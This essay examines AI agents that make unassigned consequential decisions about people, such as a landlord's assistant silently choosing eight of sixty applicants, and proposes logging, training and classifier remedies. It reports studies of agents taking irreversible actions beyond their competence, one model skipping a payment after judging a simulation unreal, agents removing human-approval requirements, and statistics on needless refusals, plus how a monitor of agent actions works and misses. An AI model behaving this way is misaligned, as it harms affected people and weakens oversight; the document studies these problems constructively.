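A deployer relies partly on what the developer tells it to classify its own use of an agent. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built *The AI Agent Index*, the first public database of deployed agents, from public information and correspondence with developers. They found plenty of information about what the agents could do and where people used them, but little about safety testing or risk management. Staufer and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most developers still shared little about safety, evaluations and effects on society.

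This is unsurprising, since capabilities help sell a product. Knowing them also helps a careful deployer foresee what an agent might decide. But a clinic choosing a scheduling agent would learn little from them about how the agent treats patients who have missed appointments. Even a developer that published everything it knew could not disclose uses it was unaware of, such as a customer who had begun using an email assistant to choose tenants.

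### What outsiders can see

A person affected by a decision sees the result and sometimes its timing. A rejection that arrives at two in the morning, four minutes after the application, suggests that software was involved, but an applicant who never hears back has no such clue. In the EU, she can ask a business whether it made an automated decision about her, but the landlord would honestly answer "no", as he did to the inspector. Paired testers can find out that landlords treat voucher holders worse, but not whether an agent is the reason.

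A regulator with legal powers can also interview recruiters, demand documents and ask to see a tool working, as New York's department has now agreed to do. It could ask the companies that sell hiring software for lists of their customers in the city and compare these with the published audits. The lists would largely establish how many employers ought to be disclosing something, a figure the academic studies lacked. This method would not work for general agents, because an email assistant's customer list would include landlords, choirs and a large share of the city's small businesses, without showing which of them use it to make consequential decisions.

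Action logs could distinguish them. A log showing that an assistant read forty applications and wrote to five people is evidence of a selection, whatever the employer believes about its hiring process. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a system that records what AI agents claim and on what basis, makes a similar case for hiring. It argues that auditors of a closed tool under New York City's law have to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs afterwards, whereas a record made for each candidate at the time would give auditors the data directly and give rejected applicants something to contest. This argument comes from the system's designers, who do not report a trial with real employers. It does address a gap in the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability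 and Back*.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and deployers to store the logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply only once a system counts as high-risk, so the records will be most complete where the provider has already acknowledged its product's purpose, and the landlord's assistant may keep none. Logs can reveal misclassified systems only if the duty to keep them applies before anyone classifies the system, as it would if the duty depended on the system's capabilities.

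Someone also has to read these entries. If 10,000 businesses each generate 200 a day, a regulator would receive two million a day, nearly all about newsletters and meetings. It could sample the entries or search them with software. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the money and technical expertise to oversee agents, and argue that intermittent checks are badly suited to agents. Each deployer has fewer entries to read, but may prefer not to read them.

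The agent's provider is probably best placed to check the agent's log. It could write one search for rankings, refusals and unanswered requests and run it for every customer. But few people want a software company examining their correspondence. A reasonable compromise would be to run the search inside the customer's own account and send only the customer an alert, such as "Your assistant chose 5 of 40 job applicants this week." The landlord could then no longer say he didn't know his assistant was making such decisions. The regulator would see the log and the alert only if it opened an investigation.

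### Can self-classification be repaired?

Defenders of use-based law can reply that New York designed and enforced its law badly. The city wrote a definition that depends on employers' internal habits, created no register, gave enforcement to an agency without expertise and rarely checked compliance. A law with clearer terms and regular inspections might work much better.

Newer laws fix some of these problems. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI for certain employment purposes, and its law defines AI broadly. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) advise employers there to look for AI features in ordinary business software as well as in hiring products. Ordinary software is the right place to look for undesignated decisions. However, the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices, so there is little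 experience to learn from. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that name the tool, its purpose and the personal data it analyses. These apply only if the tool's output is a "substantial factor" in the decision, so employers will again have to judge for themselves how much they rely on it.

Tax compliance offers some support for defenders of self-reporting. Many countries rely on people to report their own income, and this works well when somebody else reports it too. The US tax authority estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1% of wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income for which the authority gets little or no information from others. Vendors of hiring tools could similarly report which companies use them. For a general-purpose agent, the only comparable second source is the record of its actions.

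Inspections and higher fines should therefore make companies much less reluctant to disclose their automated decisions. They would help less where companies don't know these decisions are being made, although a landlord who heard of someone being fined might at least check what his AI assistant was doing.

New York could use its existing powers to test why employers don't publish audits. The department would choose 300 employers at random and have independent researchers ask each one, in confidence, whether it uses a covered tool. Inspectors would then examine the software and hiring process at all 300. Suppose they found that the law covered 120 of the employers and only 12 of those had published an audit. If most of the other 108 had told the researchers they used a covered tool, the problem would be reluctance to disclose it, but if most had sincerely said no, the problem would be ignorance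 or a definition that people can't apply.

The department could then clarify the definition, inspect regularly for two years and repeat the exercise with a new sample. A rise from 12 in 120 to 100 in 120 would be strong evidence that self-classification can be made to work, at least for products sold for hiring. A parallel study would need to follow small businesses that use general assistants, using logs to identify which had let an agent choose among people. If disclosure rose sharply for the hiring products but hardly at all among the small businesses, better enforcement would not be enough for decisions nobody assigned to an agent.

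## How agents could be trained to recognise consequential decisions

When a decision arises that neither the provider nor the deployer listed beforehand, the agent may be the only party present. The landlord's assistant had read all sixty enquiries when it matched them to eight free slots, while the landlord was probably at work.

Today's agents may not recognise consequential decisions on their own. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents running on the OpenClaw software, found that they took irreversible actions affecting users without recognising that they had exceeded their competence. On the study's scale of autonomy, a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, while a level 3 agent can also tell when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a human. The OpenClaw agents had only a level 2 understanding, but they took actions suited to level 4.

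### What the agent has to notice

An agent told to "arrange viewings with good prospects" has to recognise from the task itself that it will be making a decision about people, because the instruction doesn't mention one. Five features of the task seem most useful for this.

The task must involve an identifiable person who wants or needs something important, such as a home, medical care, a job or money they can't easily spare. The person may be named, as in the landlord's inbox, or may be only a row in the clinic's appointment book. An agent doesn't know a customer's savings, but her message often contains a clue. For example, a family without a working fridge will usually mention it.

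The agent must also be exercising discretion, which means its instructions allow more than one outcome and it picks one. For example, the agent has to choose when sixty people want eight viewings and its instructions don't say who gets them, but not when a customer asks for a refund on day twelve and the returns policy promises refunds within thirty days. Refusing a refund under a clear rule can still be a consequential decision, but the manager who wrote the rule made that decision and presumably knows it.

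The other two features are how hard the outcome is to reverse, and whether the person affected can find out about it and object. The clinic can restore a patient's appointment until somebody else takes the slot. The shop's customer can dispute the email she received, but the landlord's fifty-two applicants received nothing they could dispute.

A decision is worth noticing if it affects a person's access to an important good and the agent has discretion over the outcome. How much the agent does in response should depend on whether the decision can be reversed and whether the person can object. A refusal that the customer can challenge tomorrow may need only a note in the record. If a choice will be final by Friday and the people who lose out will never hear about it, the agent should pause before making it.

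This test is a proposal, but parts of it resemble existing work. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, defines a high-stakes instruction as one to take an irreversible action with substantial financial, reputational, medical or legal consequences. The landlord's instruction was not of that kind and fits better in the benchmark's category of ambiguous instructions, whose example is "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. An agent fails this part of the benchmark if it silently picks one meaning and acts on it, as the landlord's assistant did with "good".

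### Why single tool calls look harmless

Many safety checks for agents examine one action at a time. The table shows the information such a check would have if it were applied to the landlord's assistant.

| What the assistant does | How the step looks by itself | What it means for the applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the inbox for enquiries | Reading email | Sixty people want the same flat |
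| Opens the calendar and finds eight free slots | Reading a calendar | Most of them will miss out unless the landlord adds slots |
| Scores the messages by salary, job and covering note | A calculation that changes nothing | The applicant on housing benefit drops out of the top eight |
| Sends eight invitations | Eight polite emails | Eight people get a chance |
| Adds eight calendar entries | Routine scheduling, easy to undo | No places remain |
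| Reports that the calendar is full, and stops | No action at all | Fifty-two people hear nothing |

The assistant does the most damage in the third and last rows, which look the safest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions in twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. The lowest classes are for reading and analysing, and scoring counts as analysing. The grading would therefore place the choice of tenants among the actions without side effects, although it is a sensible way to rank the dangers of an agent that handles bank transfers.

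*Insuring Every Action* (2026) has a related limitation. It sorts agents' actions into seven classes of authority, but it classifies only actions with side effects, and leaving an email unanswered has none that software would register. It applies the classes to customer-service refunds, among other settings, with a monetary cap for each setting. The cap protects the shop from paying too much but doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

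Checking each call separately also misses the effect of ordering. Nothing is wrong with the eighth invitation, and a checker given only that email can't detect that there was a ninth applicant. Small steps can add up too. If the clinic's agent moved a patient's appointment back by one week five times, each change would be minor and reversible, but she would still wait five extra weeks.

A better approach is for the agent to list, before it acts, everyone who has asked for something and what each of them is about to get. The landlord's assistant would have found that eight of the sixty enquirers were about to get viewings and the other fifty-two were about to get nothing. It could have done this after the second row of the table, before anyone had lost anything.

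### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading AI companies have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow, from other people, whose interests it should take into account. The landlord is a principal, while the applicants are among the other people. Similarly, in a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests.

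Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. It compares this to how a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more to blame than one who does so on the client's orders. The principle fits decisions nobody assigned, such as the assistant's choice to rank people by salary when the landlord had asked only for viewings. When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

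It also helps Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, because its answers work more like policies than individual choices. One landlord who prefers salaried tenants has little effect on a city, but an assistant that infers the same preference in a thousand landlords' inboxes could shut benefit claimants out of much of the rental market.

Anthropic prefers that Claude raise concerns before starting a task, like a surgeon who declines an operation instead of stopping halfway through. But Anthropic also considers it a fault to ask unnecessary questions during simple agentic tasks, and says that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe.

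OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on agreement with the user. The assistant should work within a "scope of autonomy" that sets out which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant confirms the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget before booking anything. The scope should resolve the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values, but it shouldn't be so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything.

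Within that scope, the assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and disturb users and "non-users" as little as possible. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. They don't include leaving somebody's message unanswered. In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotions. The assistant proposes to show the user the newsletters first and to archive the promotions rather than delete them. An assistant that took the same care with would-be tenants would have shown the landlord all sixty names.

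OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date these principles to September 2025 and mention no change to them in the August 2026 update. Both companies have therefore accepted that an agent should care about outsiders and sometimes stop. But they leave the model to recognise that arranging viewings can mean choosing who gets a home.

### A training method

Training would begin with a written standard, which is the step companies have the most experience with. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce artificial training examples and to rank the model's responses. One proposal is to add a short passage on undesignated decisions to a company's standard. The passage would describe the five features and tell the agent to find out how the user wants to choose before it chooses among people who need something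 important. The agent would probably learn more from a few difficult examples than from a longer rule.

The next step is to build simulated training tasks that contain a hidden decision. Researchers already use simulated tasks for testing. *AgentAbstain* defines a proper pause for each type of problem, and *AURA-Eval* (2026) sorts an agent's response to a risky step into six categories: carrying on, asking for clarification, asking for confirmation, gathering information, offering an alternative and refusing. For training, the designers would have to write instructions that don't reveal the danger. They would avoid words such as "select" and "eligible" and make the decision arise from the data, for example with sixty enquiries in the inbox and eight gaps in the calendar. The inboxes would also need to be realistic, since Claude Fable 5 skipped a payment in a simulation after reasoning that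 the customers weren't real. OpenAI tells its models to act as if side effects are real even when the models are probably in a simulation.

Another proposal is to give each of these tasks a twin that uses the same tool calls but doesn't seriously affect anyone. In the landlord's twin, sixty members of a choir have each emailed a song suggestion, and the secretary asks the assistant to fill eight rehearsal slots. The assistant should read and rank the emails, send eight replies and add eight calendar entries without interrupting anyone. Without such pairs, a model could learn to pause whenever it ranks emails, which would make it frustrating to use. Other twins would keep the subject but remove the choice, such as eight enquiries about a flat with eight slots free. A model that paused there would have learned to react to the word "flat".

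The next step is fine-tuning, in which trainers show the model worked examples and adjust it to make similar responses more likely. Half the examples might show an agent noticing the decision and asking about it, and the other half an agent finishing the twin task without asking. The reasoning in the examples matters as well as the final action. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) concludes that reliable escalation requires training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and the costs of a decision. OpenAI already uses a related technique called deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written policies before they answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such techniques as helpful but incomplete. Applying them to undesignated decisions is a proposal.

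After fine-tuning, the model would practise on new tasks and receive a score for each attempt, a process called reinforcement learning. *Act or Escalate?* provides a starting point for the score. Acting on a wrong judgement causes a loss, while escalating takes a human's time. The agent should therefore escalate when the chance of error multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost of asking. If wrongly refusing a refund costs the fridge customer £300 and a staff member's time costs £3, the agent should ask whenever it is more than 1% likely to be wrong. For a £15 shelf, the threshold is 20%.

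This calculation works only if the loss includes harm to the customer. If the shop counts only its own money, a wrongful refusal looks like a gain of £300, and by this calculation the agent should never ask.

The landlord's case is harder because there is no correct list of eight applicants. Another proposal is to score whether the agent noticed the decision, since whoever built the simulation knows if it contains one. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for pausing over a real decision, loses 4 for missing one, loses 1 for a needless interruption and gets 0 for finishing a routine task without pausing. If it estimates the probability of a consequential decision as *p*, it can expect 2*p* − 1 points from pausing and −4*p* from carrying on, so it does better by pausing whenever *p* is above one in six. If it loses 6 points for a needless interruption instead, the threshold rises to about 55%.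 The trainers therefore have to decide how many unnecessary questions to the choir they would accept for one necessary question to the landlord, and they should publish their answer.

The score should also depend on what the agent asks, because an agent could otherwise earn points by asking "Shall I proceed?" before every task. A question should earn credit only if it identifies the choice and the people affected. *AgentAbstain* similarly gives no credit to an agent that fails to complete a risky action only because something in its environment stopped it.

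Finally, the trainers should test the agent in fields they left out of training. They might train it on flats, refunds and medical appointments, then test it on nursery places, legal aid and beds in a care home. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. An agent that recognises consequential decisions only in the fields it has practised has in effect memorised a list like the one in Annex III of the AI Act. This proposed test is the most important one because the agent is being trained to catch decisions that nobody put on a list.

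### Separate classifiers and the four-level scheme

A provider could have a second model read the agent's record and flag consequential decisions, instead of training the agent to recognise them. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes an evaluator that takes the agent's history so far and its next action, and returns a risk level, its confidence, an explanation and one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. "Review" sends the action to a human or to a second set of rules.

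A separate classifier isn't rewarded for filling the landlord's calendar, so it is less likely to overlook a problem. A provider can update it without retraining the agent, and use it with agents built on different models. It can also read a whole week of records and detect that the clinic keeps moving the same patients.

But a classifier that runs only when the agent takes an action will never examine the landlord's silence, because ignoring someone isn't an action. The provider could fix this by also running the classifier before the first outgoing message and again, with a list of everyone who wrote in, when the agent reports that it has finished.

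A classifier also needs suitable categories, and those in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) are unusually good. Its failures include inaction, and its consequences include lost opportunity and allocative harm, meaning an unfair distribution of something valuable. Together these describe the case of the fifty-two applicants quite well. However, the categories are used only after a first stage has classified the behaviour as unsafe, and that stage might easily classify eight polite invitations as safe. The classifier would have to treat the landlord's record as worth examining even though the assistant had used each tool properly and followed its instructions.

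The agent's one advantage over the classifier is that it can stop before it has formed a plan. It could ask the landlord about his criteria as soon as it sees the eight slots, whereas a classifier would probably flag the problem later, when the ranking was finished. Using both would be sensible, particularly if they came from different companies and so missed different cases.

A third approach, proposed by Nannini and colleagues, maps decisions at four levels: domain, process, decision type and action. For the shop, the domain might be customer service, the process returns, the decision type refusing a refund for faulty goods, and the action one email to one customer. The email inherits the applicable laws, the level of risk and the list of people with a stake in it from the levels above. Maintainers can make local exceptions at any level. When the agent proposes an action, the system combines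 these inherited facts with live information, such as the model's confidence and the characteristics of the affected person, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. The same type of decision may therefore need human oversight in some cases but not others.

The scheme helps work out what should follow once a decision has been identified, but it doesn't identify the decision. An ordinary system would probably file the landlord's invitations under personal assistance, scheduling and inviting someone to a meeting, where very light rules apply. They belong under housing, letting and choosing applicants. A trained agent or a classifier would have to recognise this.

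In return, the scheme makes surprises easier to handle. Nobody running a snack shop would have prepared for Claudius to offer someone a security job. But a general scheme would already include a category for job offers, so the system could apply the relevant rules as soon as it recognised that it was making one.

### After the agent notices

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that in high-stakes fields an agent should ask for clarification or abstain rather than make a confident error. When nobody has assigned the decision to the agent, asking is usually much better than abstaining. If the landlord's assistant refused the task, for example, none of the sixty applicants would get a reply.

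The most useful question for the assistant to ask the landlord is how he wants to choose. It could tell him that sixty people want eight viewings and offer some criteria, such as the order in which they wrote, a random draw, or requirements that he specifies. It could also suggest a way to put off the choice, such as an open afternoon when anyone can see the flat. The landlord might still choose unfairly, but he would know he was choosing, and his duties under laws such as Colorado's would no longer surprise him.

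An agent can often continue with part of the task while it waits. *AgentAbstain* counts this as a proper response if the agent completes the safe parts and holds back the dangerous one. The clinic's agent could send reminder texts immediately and ask the manager before moving any appointments. The shop's agent could close the easy tickets and collect photographs of the faulty fridge.

Pausing can also harm people. The fridge customer has nowhere to keep her food while she waits for a reply from a manager who is on holiday. An agent therefore needs a deadline for replies and a default action if none arrives. OpenAI advises models to make a safe guess when they can, and to minimise irreversible harm when an agent's user has left the goals unclear. The landlord's agent might offer the eight slots in order of enquiry and tell everyone else that they are on a waiting list.

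Recording reasons is much less disruptive than interrupting someone, so the agent can do it for smaller decisions too. Before acting, the agent should write down what it will do about each message, why, and how to reverse the outcome. The *Model Spec* already says assistants should document their actions and outline ways to undo them when they plan something irreversible.

Telling the affected person is more delicate because the agent works for somebody else. OpenAI forbids its models to contact people on their own initiative to resolve a user's problem, or to act as enforcers of law or morality. This limit is reasonable, since few landlords would accept an assistant that told applicants the landlord might have broken the law. The assistant can instead draft fifty-two short replies and ask the landlord to approve them. A deployer could also authorise the assistant in advance to answer everyone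 who asks for something.

Escalating to someone other than the user makes sense when the user lacks the authority or knowledge to decide. If a receptionist asks a clinic's agent to tidy the appointment book, the agent should ask a clinician, rather than the receptionist, to approve moving sick patients.

### Three objections

Legal definitions differ by place, so an agent trained on one jurisdiction's rules would be wrong in another. For example, Colorado's act covers choosing tenants, but the EU's high-risk list doesn't name it. Training an agent on all these definitions would be expensive, and legislators would keep changing them.

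The best reply is to train the agent on facts instead of legal categories. Sixty people competing for eight viewings is the same fact in Denver, London or Madrid. Once the agent has recognised it, Nannini and colleagues' scheme can attach the local rules, which a lawyer can update without changing the model. Some difficulty remains because the five features cover more decisions than most laws do, so deployers will sometimes have to answer questions that no law required the agent to ask. A deployer could reduce this burden by having the agent record decisions that are both minor and outside the local law instead of asking about them.

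A more technical objection is that companies train agents to finish tasks, and every pause delays that. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts its Model Spec, and that models must balance controlling side effects against completing the task quickly and effectively. In the scoring example, if the trainers add 5 points for every task the agent finishes without stopping, the agent never gains by pausing, even when it is certain that it has found a consequential decision.

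Trainers can remove this incentive by giving the agent the same 5 points when it finishes after the user has answered its question. The threshold then returns to one in six. But a provider that later fine-tunes the model to clear support queues faster could undo this training without noticing. Somebody would therefore have to repeat the tests on the finished product.

The most serious objection is that companies may prefer an agent that doesn't notice when it is making a consequential decision. A question to the landlord slows him down, and a record of the decision can become evidence against him. Under Colorado's act, a deployer can lose the usual chance to fix a violation because of what it knew, and a component maker can lose its exemption for the same reason. A cautious lawyer might well advise a provider not to train agents to recognise these decisions.

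Some companies have reasons to want it anyway. A letting firm with thousands of flats would rather have its own software flag a biased ranking than face a class action over it. But the landlord with one flat won't pay extra for an assistant that asks him awkward questions, and a provider competing for his custom won't add the feature for free. So the law would have to change the incentives. As with unread logs, it could treat deployers as knowing whatever a competent agent would have told them, so that they gain no legal advantage by leaving the ability out. It could also reduce penalties for those who acted promptly on a warning.

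Even a well-trained agent can't take over the duty. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects that Anthropic gives Claude a professional's discretion without a professional's accountability, because Claude has no licence to lose and nobody can sue it. This is a strong argument against letting the agent decide which applicants deserve a viewing, but a much weaker one against having it pass that choice to the landlord, whom an applicant can sue. When the agent fails to notice a decision, though, nobody accountable has made it, so the provider or the deployer would still have to be responsible for what the agent missed.

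## How well agents recognise such decisions, and what errors cost

A landlord can rely on his AI assistant to warn him only if it does so nearly every time a warning is needed and rarely otherwise. No published experiment appears to have tested whether agents can do this for decisions nobody assigned to them. The closest research tests whether agents stop before an action that is risky, irreversible or based on an unclear instruction.

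### Knowing, noticing and stopping

An agent may know that a kind of action is risky and still not notice when it is about to take one, or notice and carry on. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested these abilities separately in 328 cases where an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether anyone needed them. They described each case to a model in general terms and asked whether the action was risky, then showed it the full record and asked again. They then put the model in the agent's place just before the risky step. Models recognised over 98% of the risks from the general description and about 78% from the full record, but in the agent's place they acted safely only 13% of the time on average.

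These models are now old, and the researchers chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so 13% is far too low an estimate for ordinary work. The gap between the three results is more informative. A model could explain why ranking tenants by salary might be unlawful and still rank them that way when it had sixty emails to answer.

Newer models have a similar gap. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar tasks. The models judged whether an agent should take a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then gave them tools and had them carry out 48 of the tasks. Every model asked the user less often when doing the work than when judging it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases in the first test and 4.2% in the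 second. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, for example, the models had to think of the action themselves and nothing mentioned permission, which is also how an agent would meet an undesignated decision.

*AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop on the other, which differs by a single change. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, while random guessing would get at most 25%. In the high-stakes category, scores ranged from 6.7% to 53.3%. In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that information from a tool but continued anyway. The landlord's assistant was in the same position once it had read all sixty enquiries.

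Claude and Gemini models became better at stopping from one generation to the next, while OpenAI's and DeepSeek's became better at finishing tasks but worse at stopping. When an agent carries on, the user may never find out that there was a choice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that agents usually proceed silently, leaving no record of their assumptions and no opportunity for a human to intervene.

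*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looked for an explanation inside three open-weight models. A model's internal state still contained information about whether an action was safe while the model was choosing what to do. But when the researchers altered that state to make the model judge more actions unsafe, its preference for taking those actions changed much less than its judgments did. Teaching an agent to describe consequential decisions correctly may therefore do little to make it pause before one, so training has to reward the pause itself.

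A separate checker can use what a model knows. Tang and colleagues had one step rewrite the record as a short general description, and a second copy of the model then reviewed each proposed action. With this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely in 80% of cases, compared with 18% on its own and 55% with only added safety instructions. In the landlord's case, the description might read "Sixty people asked to see a flat, and the assistant is about to answer eight," which is much easier to judge than a long record of emails and calendar entries.

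### What makes an agent ask

Pochampally also tested which features of a task affect a model's answer, using pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in only one feature. When the user's instruction no longer covered the proposed action, each model's rate of taking it fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough because about half of those pairs also changed something else.

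This pattern is a problem for decisions nobody assigned to the agent. The landlord did ask for viewings, so the eight invitations seem to be within his instruction, and the model lacks the strongest reason to stop. It would have to stop because of the stakes or because the outcome is hard to reverse, and models respond to these much less consistently.

Coding agents show the same weakness. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave them unclear instructions about running software systems and found that they asked no more often as the possible damage grew. When they stopped, they almost always asked a question or silently left the job undone, rather than refusing. One model asked questions about three times as often in software that probably made the option to ask more prominent, which suggests that providers could get agents to ask more without retraining the models.

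It is also unclear whether agents consider people outside the conversation. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that current agents have no coherent picture of whom they serve, who else their actions might affect and what they owe to each. The experiments on when agents ask before acting mostly vary permission, clarity, stakes and reversibility, without separating a loss to the user from an equal loss to a stranger. An assistant that always asks before deleting the landlord's photographs might still ignore an applicant without asking.

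Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. A provider could therefore add a rule to its assistant's standing instructions, such as "If more people want something important than can have it, ask the user how to choose." This would be far cheaper than training and is well worth trying. But Pochampally's cases were short and stated the relevant facts, whereas the landlord's assistant would have to recognise for itself that sixty enquiries and eight free slots meant the rule applied.

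Long tasks may make agents less careful. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2026) tested nine models in 157 simulated office conversations of up to twenty turns. In most of them, the user began with harmless edits and later requested a dangerous one, such as removing the need for human approval from a company's release policy. The agents made the dangerous change in 44.4% of the scored cases, and were more likely to make it after some harmless requests than when it came first. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The benchmark includes settings from the AI Act's high-risk list, but the user asks for the harmful step, so it does not test decisions that nobody assigned to the agent. Still, the clinic's agent might be less likely to question its first postponement if it came after a month of routine reminders.

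### Agents that stop too often

Some experiments find that models are instead too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) showed models 106 proposed workplace actions, including some about hiring, credit and benefits, along with the evidence for each. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models held up 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held up. In one scenario, all 30 combinations held up a lender's plan to raise a customer's credit limit, even though the lender had completed and signed its fairness checks. The rate of needless holds depends on who decides the right answers, and it rose to 41.1% when Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three other raters instead of their own.

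*AgentBoundary* (2026) tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on 4,000 tool-use tasks. It varied how risky an action looked separately from whether the agent had permission to take it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

These results are compatible with the others. Serdar and Mertayak showed the model a decision and asked about it, which never happens with an undesignated decision. The agents in *AgentBoundary* could find evidence during the task that they lacked permission, whereas nothing in the landlord's inbox forbids choosing by salary. An agent could therefore make both kinds of mistake. It might interrupt the clinic whenever it opened a patient's record, because medical records look sensitive, yet postpone appointments without asking, because rescheduling looks like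 office work.

### A direct test

Researchers could test agents directly with pairs of jobs like those in the proposed training, where one job contains a hidden choice between people and the other does not. The test pairs would use fields and wording the agents had never seen. Researchers could give 200 pairs to ten agents and record whether each agent, before sending its first message, told the user that it was about to choose between people and who those people were.

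After each run, researchers would show the agent its own record and ask whether it had made a decision that affected someone's access to something important. An agent that found 80% of the hidden decisions in its records but had warned the user about only 10% would mainly need training to act on what it can already recognise. If it found only 15%, failing to notice them would be the bigger problem.

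Some of the tasks should vary who bears the loss. In one version, the assistant would decide which eight of the landlord's sixty overdue bills to pay first. In the other, it would decide which eight of sixty applicants could see the flat. An agent that asked about the bills but not the applicants would be looking after only its user.

The researchers should report results for the pairs as well as an overall score. Pochampally's simple keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs. A regulator that accepted a single accuracy figure as proof of good judgement could approve a system that is just as crude.

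The test would also need many more routine jobs to measure false alarms. An agent that raised none in 200 routine jobs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%. Researchers would need about 600 routine jobs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%.

### Fifty decisions among 10,000 actions

Small differences in a detector's false alarm rate matter because consequential decisions are probably rare among everything an agent does. Suppose a clinic group's agents take 10,000 actions a week, of which 50 are consequential decisions. A detector that catches 90% of these decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950 actions raises 45 correct alarms and about 498 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.5% instead, it raises about 50 false alarms, and about 47% of its alarms are correct.

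Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a real detector that checks the actions of the company's programming agent. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions and misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The table applies those rates to the clinic group's week.

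| Detector | Consequential decisions caught | Other actions wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, less precise | 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Invented, more precise | 90% | 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 47 | 846 | 5% |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 83% | 0.4% | 42 | 40 | 51% |

The second stage makes the alarms much more useful, but the detector then misses eight or nine of the 50 decisions instead of about three. A detector for decisions about people might well do worse, because Anthropic's detector looks for dangers such as destroyed data and leaked secrets, which are easier to define than an unfair delay. To protect the detector from hostile text, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's commands but not what the agent has read. A detector with the same design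 would receive the landlord's instruction and the eight invitations but none of the sixty enquiries.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A detector could easily make the same mistake with the landlord, who asked for "good prospects" but never agreed to choose them by salary.

False alarms are less of a problem where consequential decisions are common. If half of a shop's 10,000 actions decided refunds, about 95% of the less precise detector's alarms would be correct. But the shop would probably already know that its agent decides refunds. Alarms are least reliable where such decisions are rare, which is also where people are least likely to have foreseen them. Raising one alarm per task instead of one per action would help, since the landlord needs to be told only once that his assistant is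 choosing among applicants.

### When a pause is worth its cost

The rule for pausing over a refund also works for alarms like these. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a consequential decision, *L* the loss that a review would avoid if it is one, and *c* the loss from the review itself, including staff time and any harm to people who have to wait. Carrying on adds an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while pausing always adds *c*, so the agent should escalate when *p* is greater than *c* / *L*.

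Suppose a nurse can check a flagged change to the appointment book for £4. An unreviewed postponement costs the patient £200 on average, counting the many patients who come to no harm, and costs the clinic £10 in complaints and rebooking. If the nurse corrects every harmful change, *L* is £210 and the agent should escalate whenever *p* is above about 1.9%. Even the less precise detector's alarms are worth checking, because about 8% of them are right. In a week, the nurse's checks would cost about £2,170 and avoid £9,450 in losses.

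As with the shop's refunds, the answer is very different if the clinic leaves out the other person's loss. *L* falls to £10 and the threshold rises to 40%. The same checks would then cost £2,170 and save the clinic £450, so a manager who considered only the clinic's budget would switch off the alarms.

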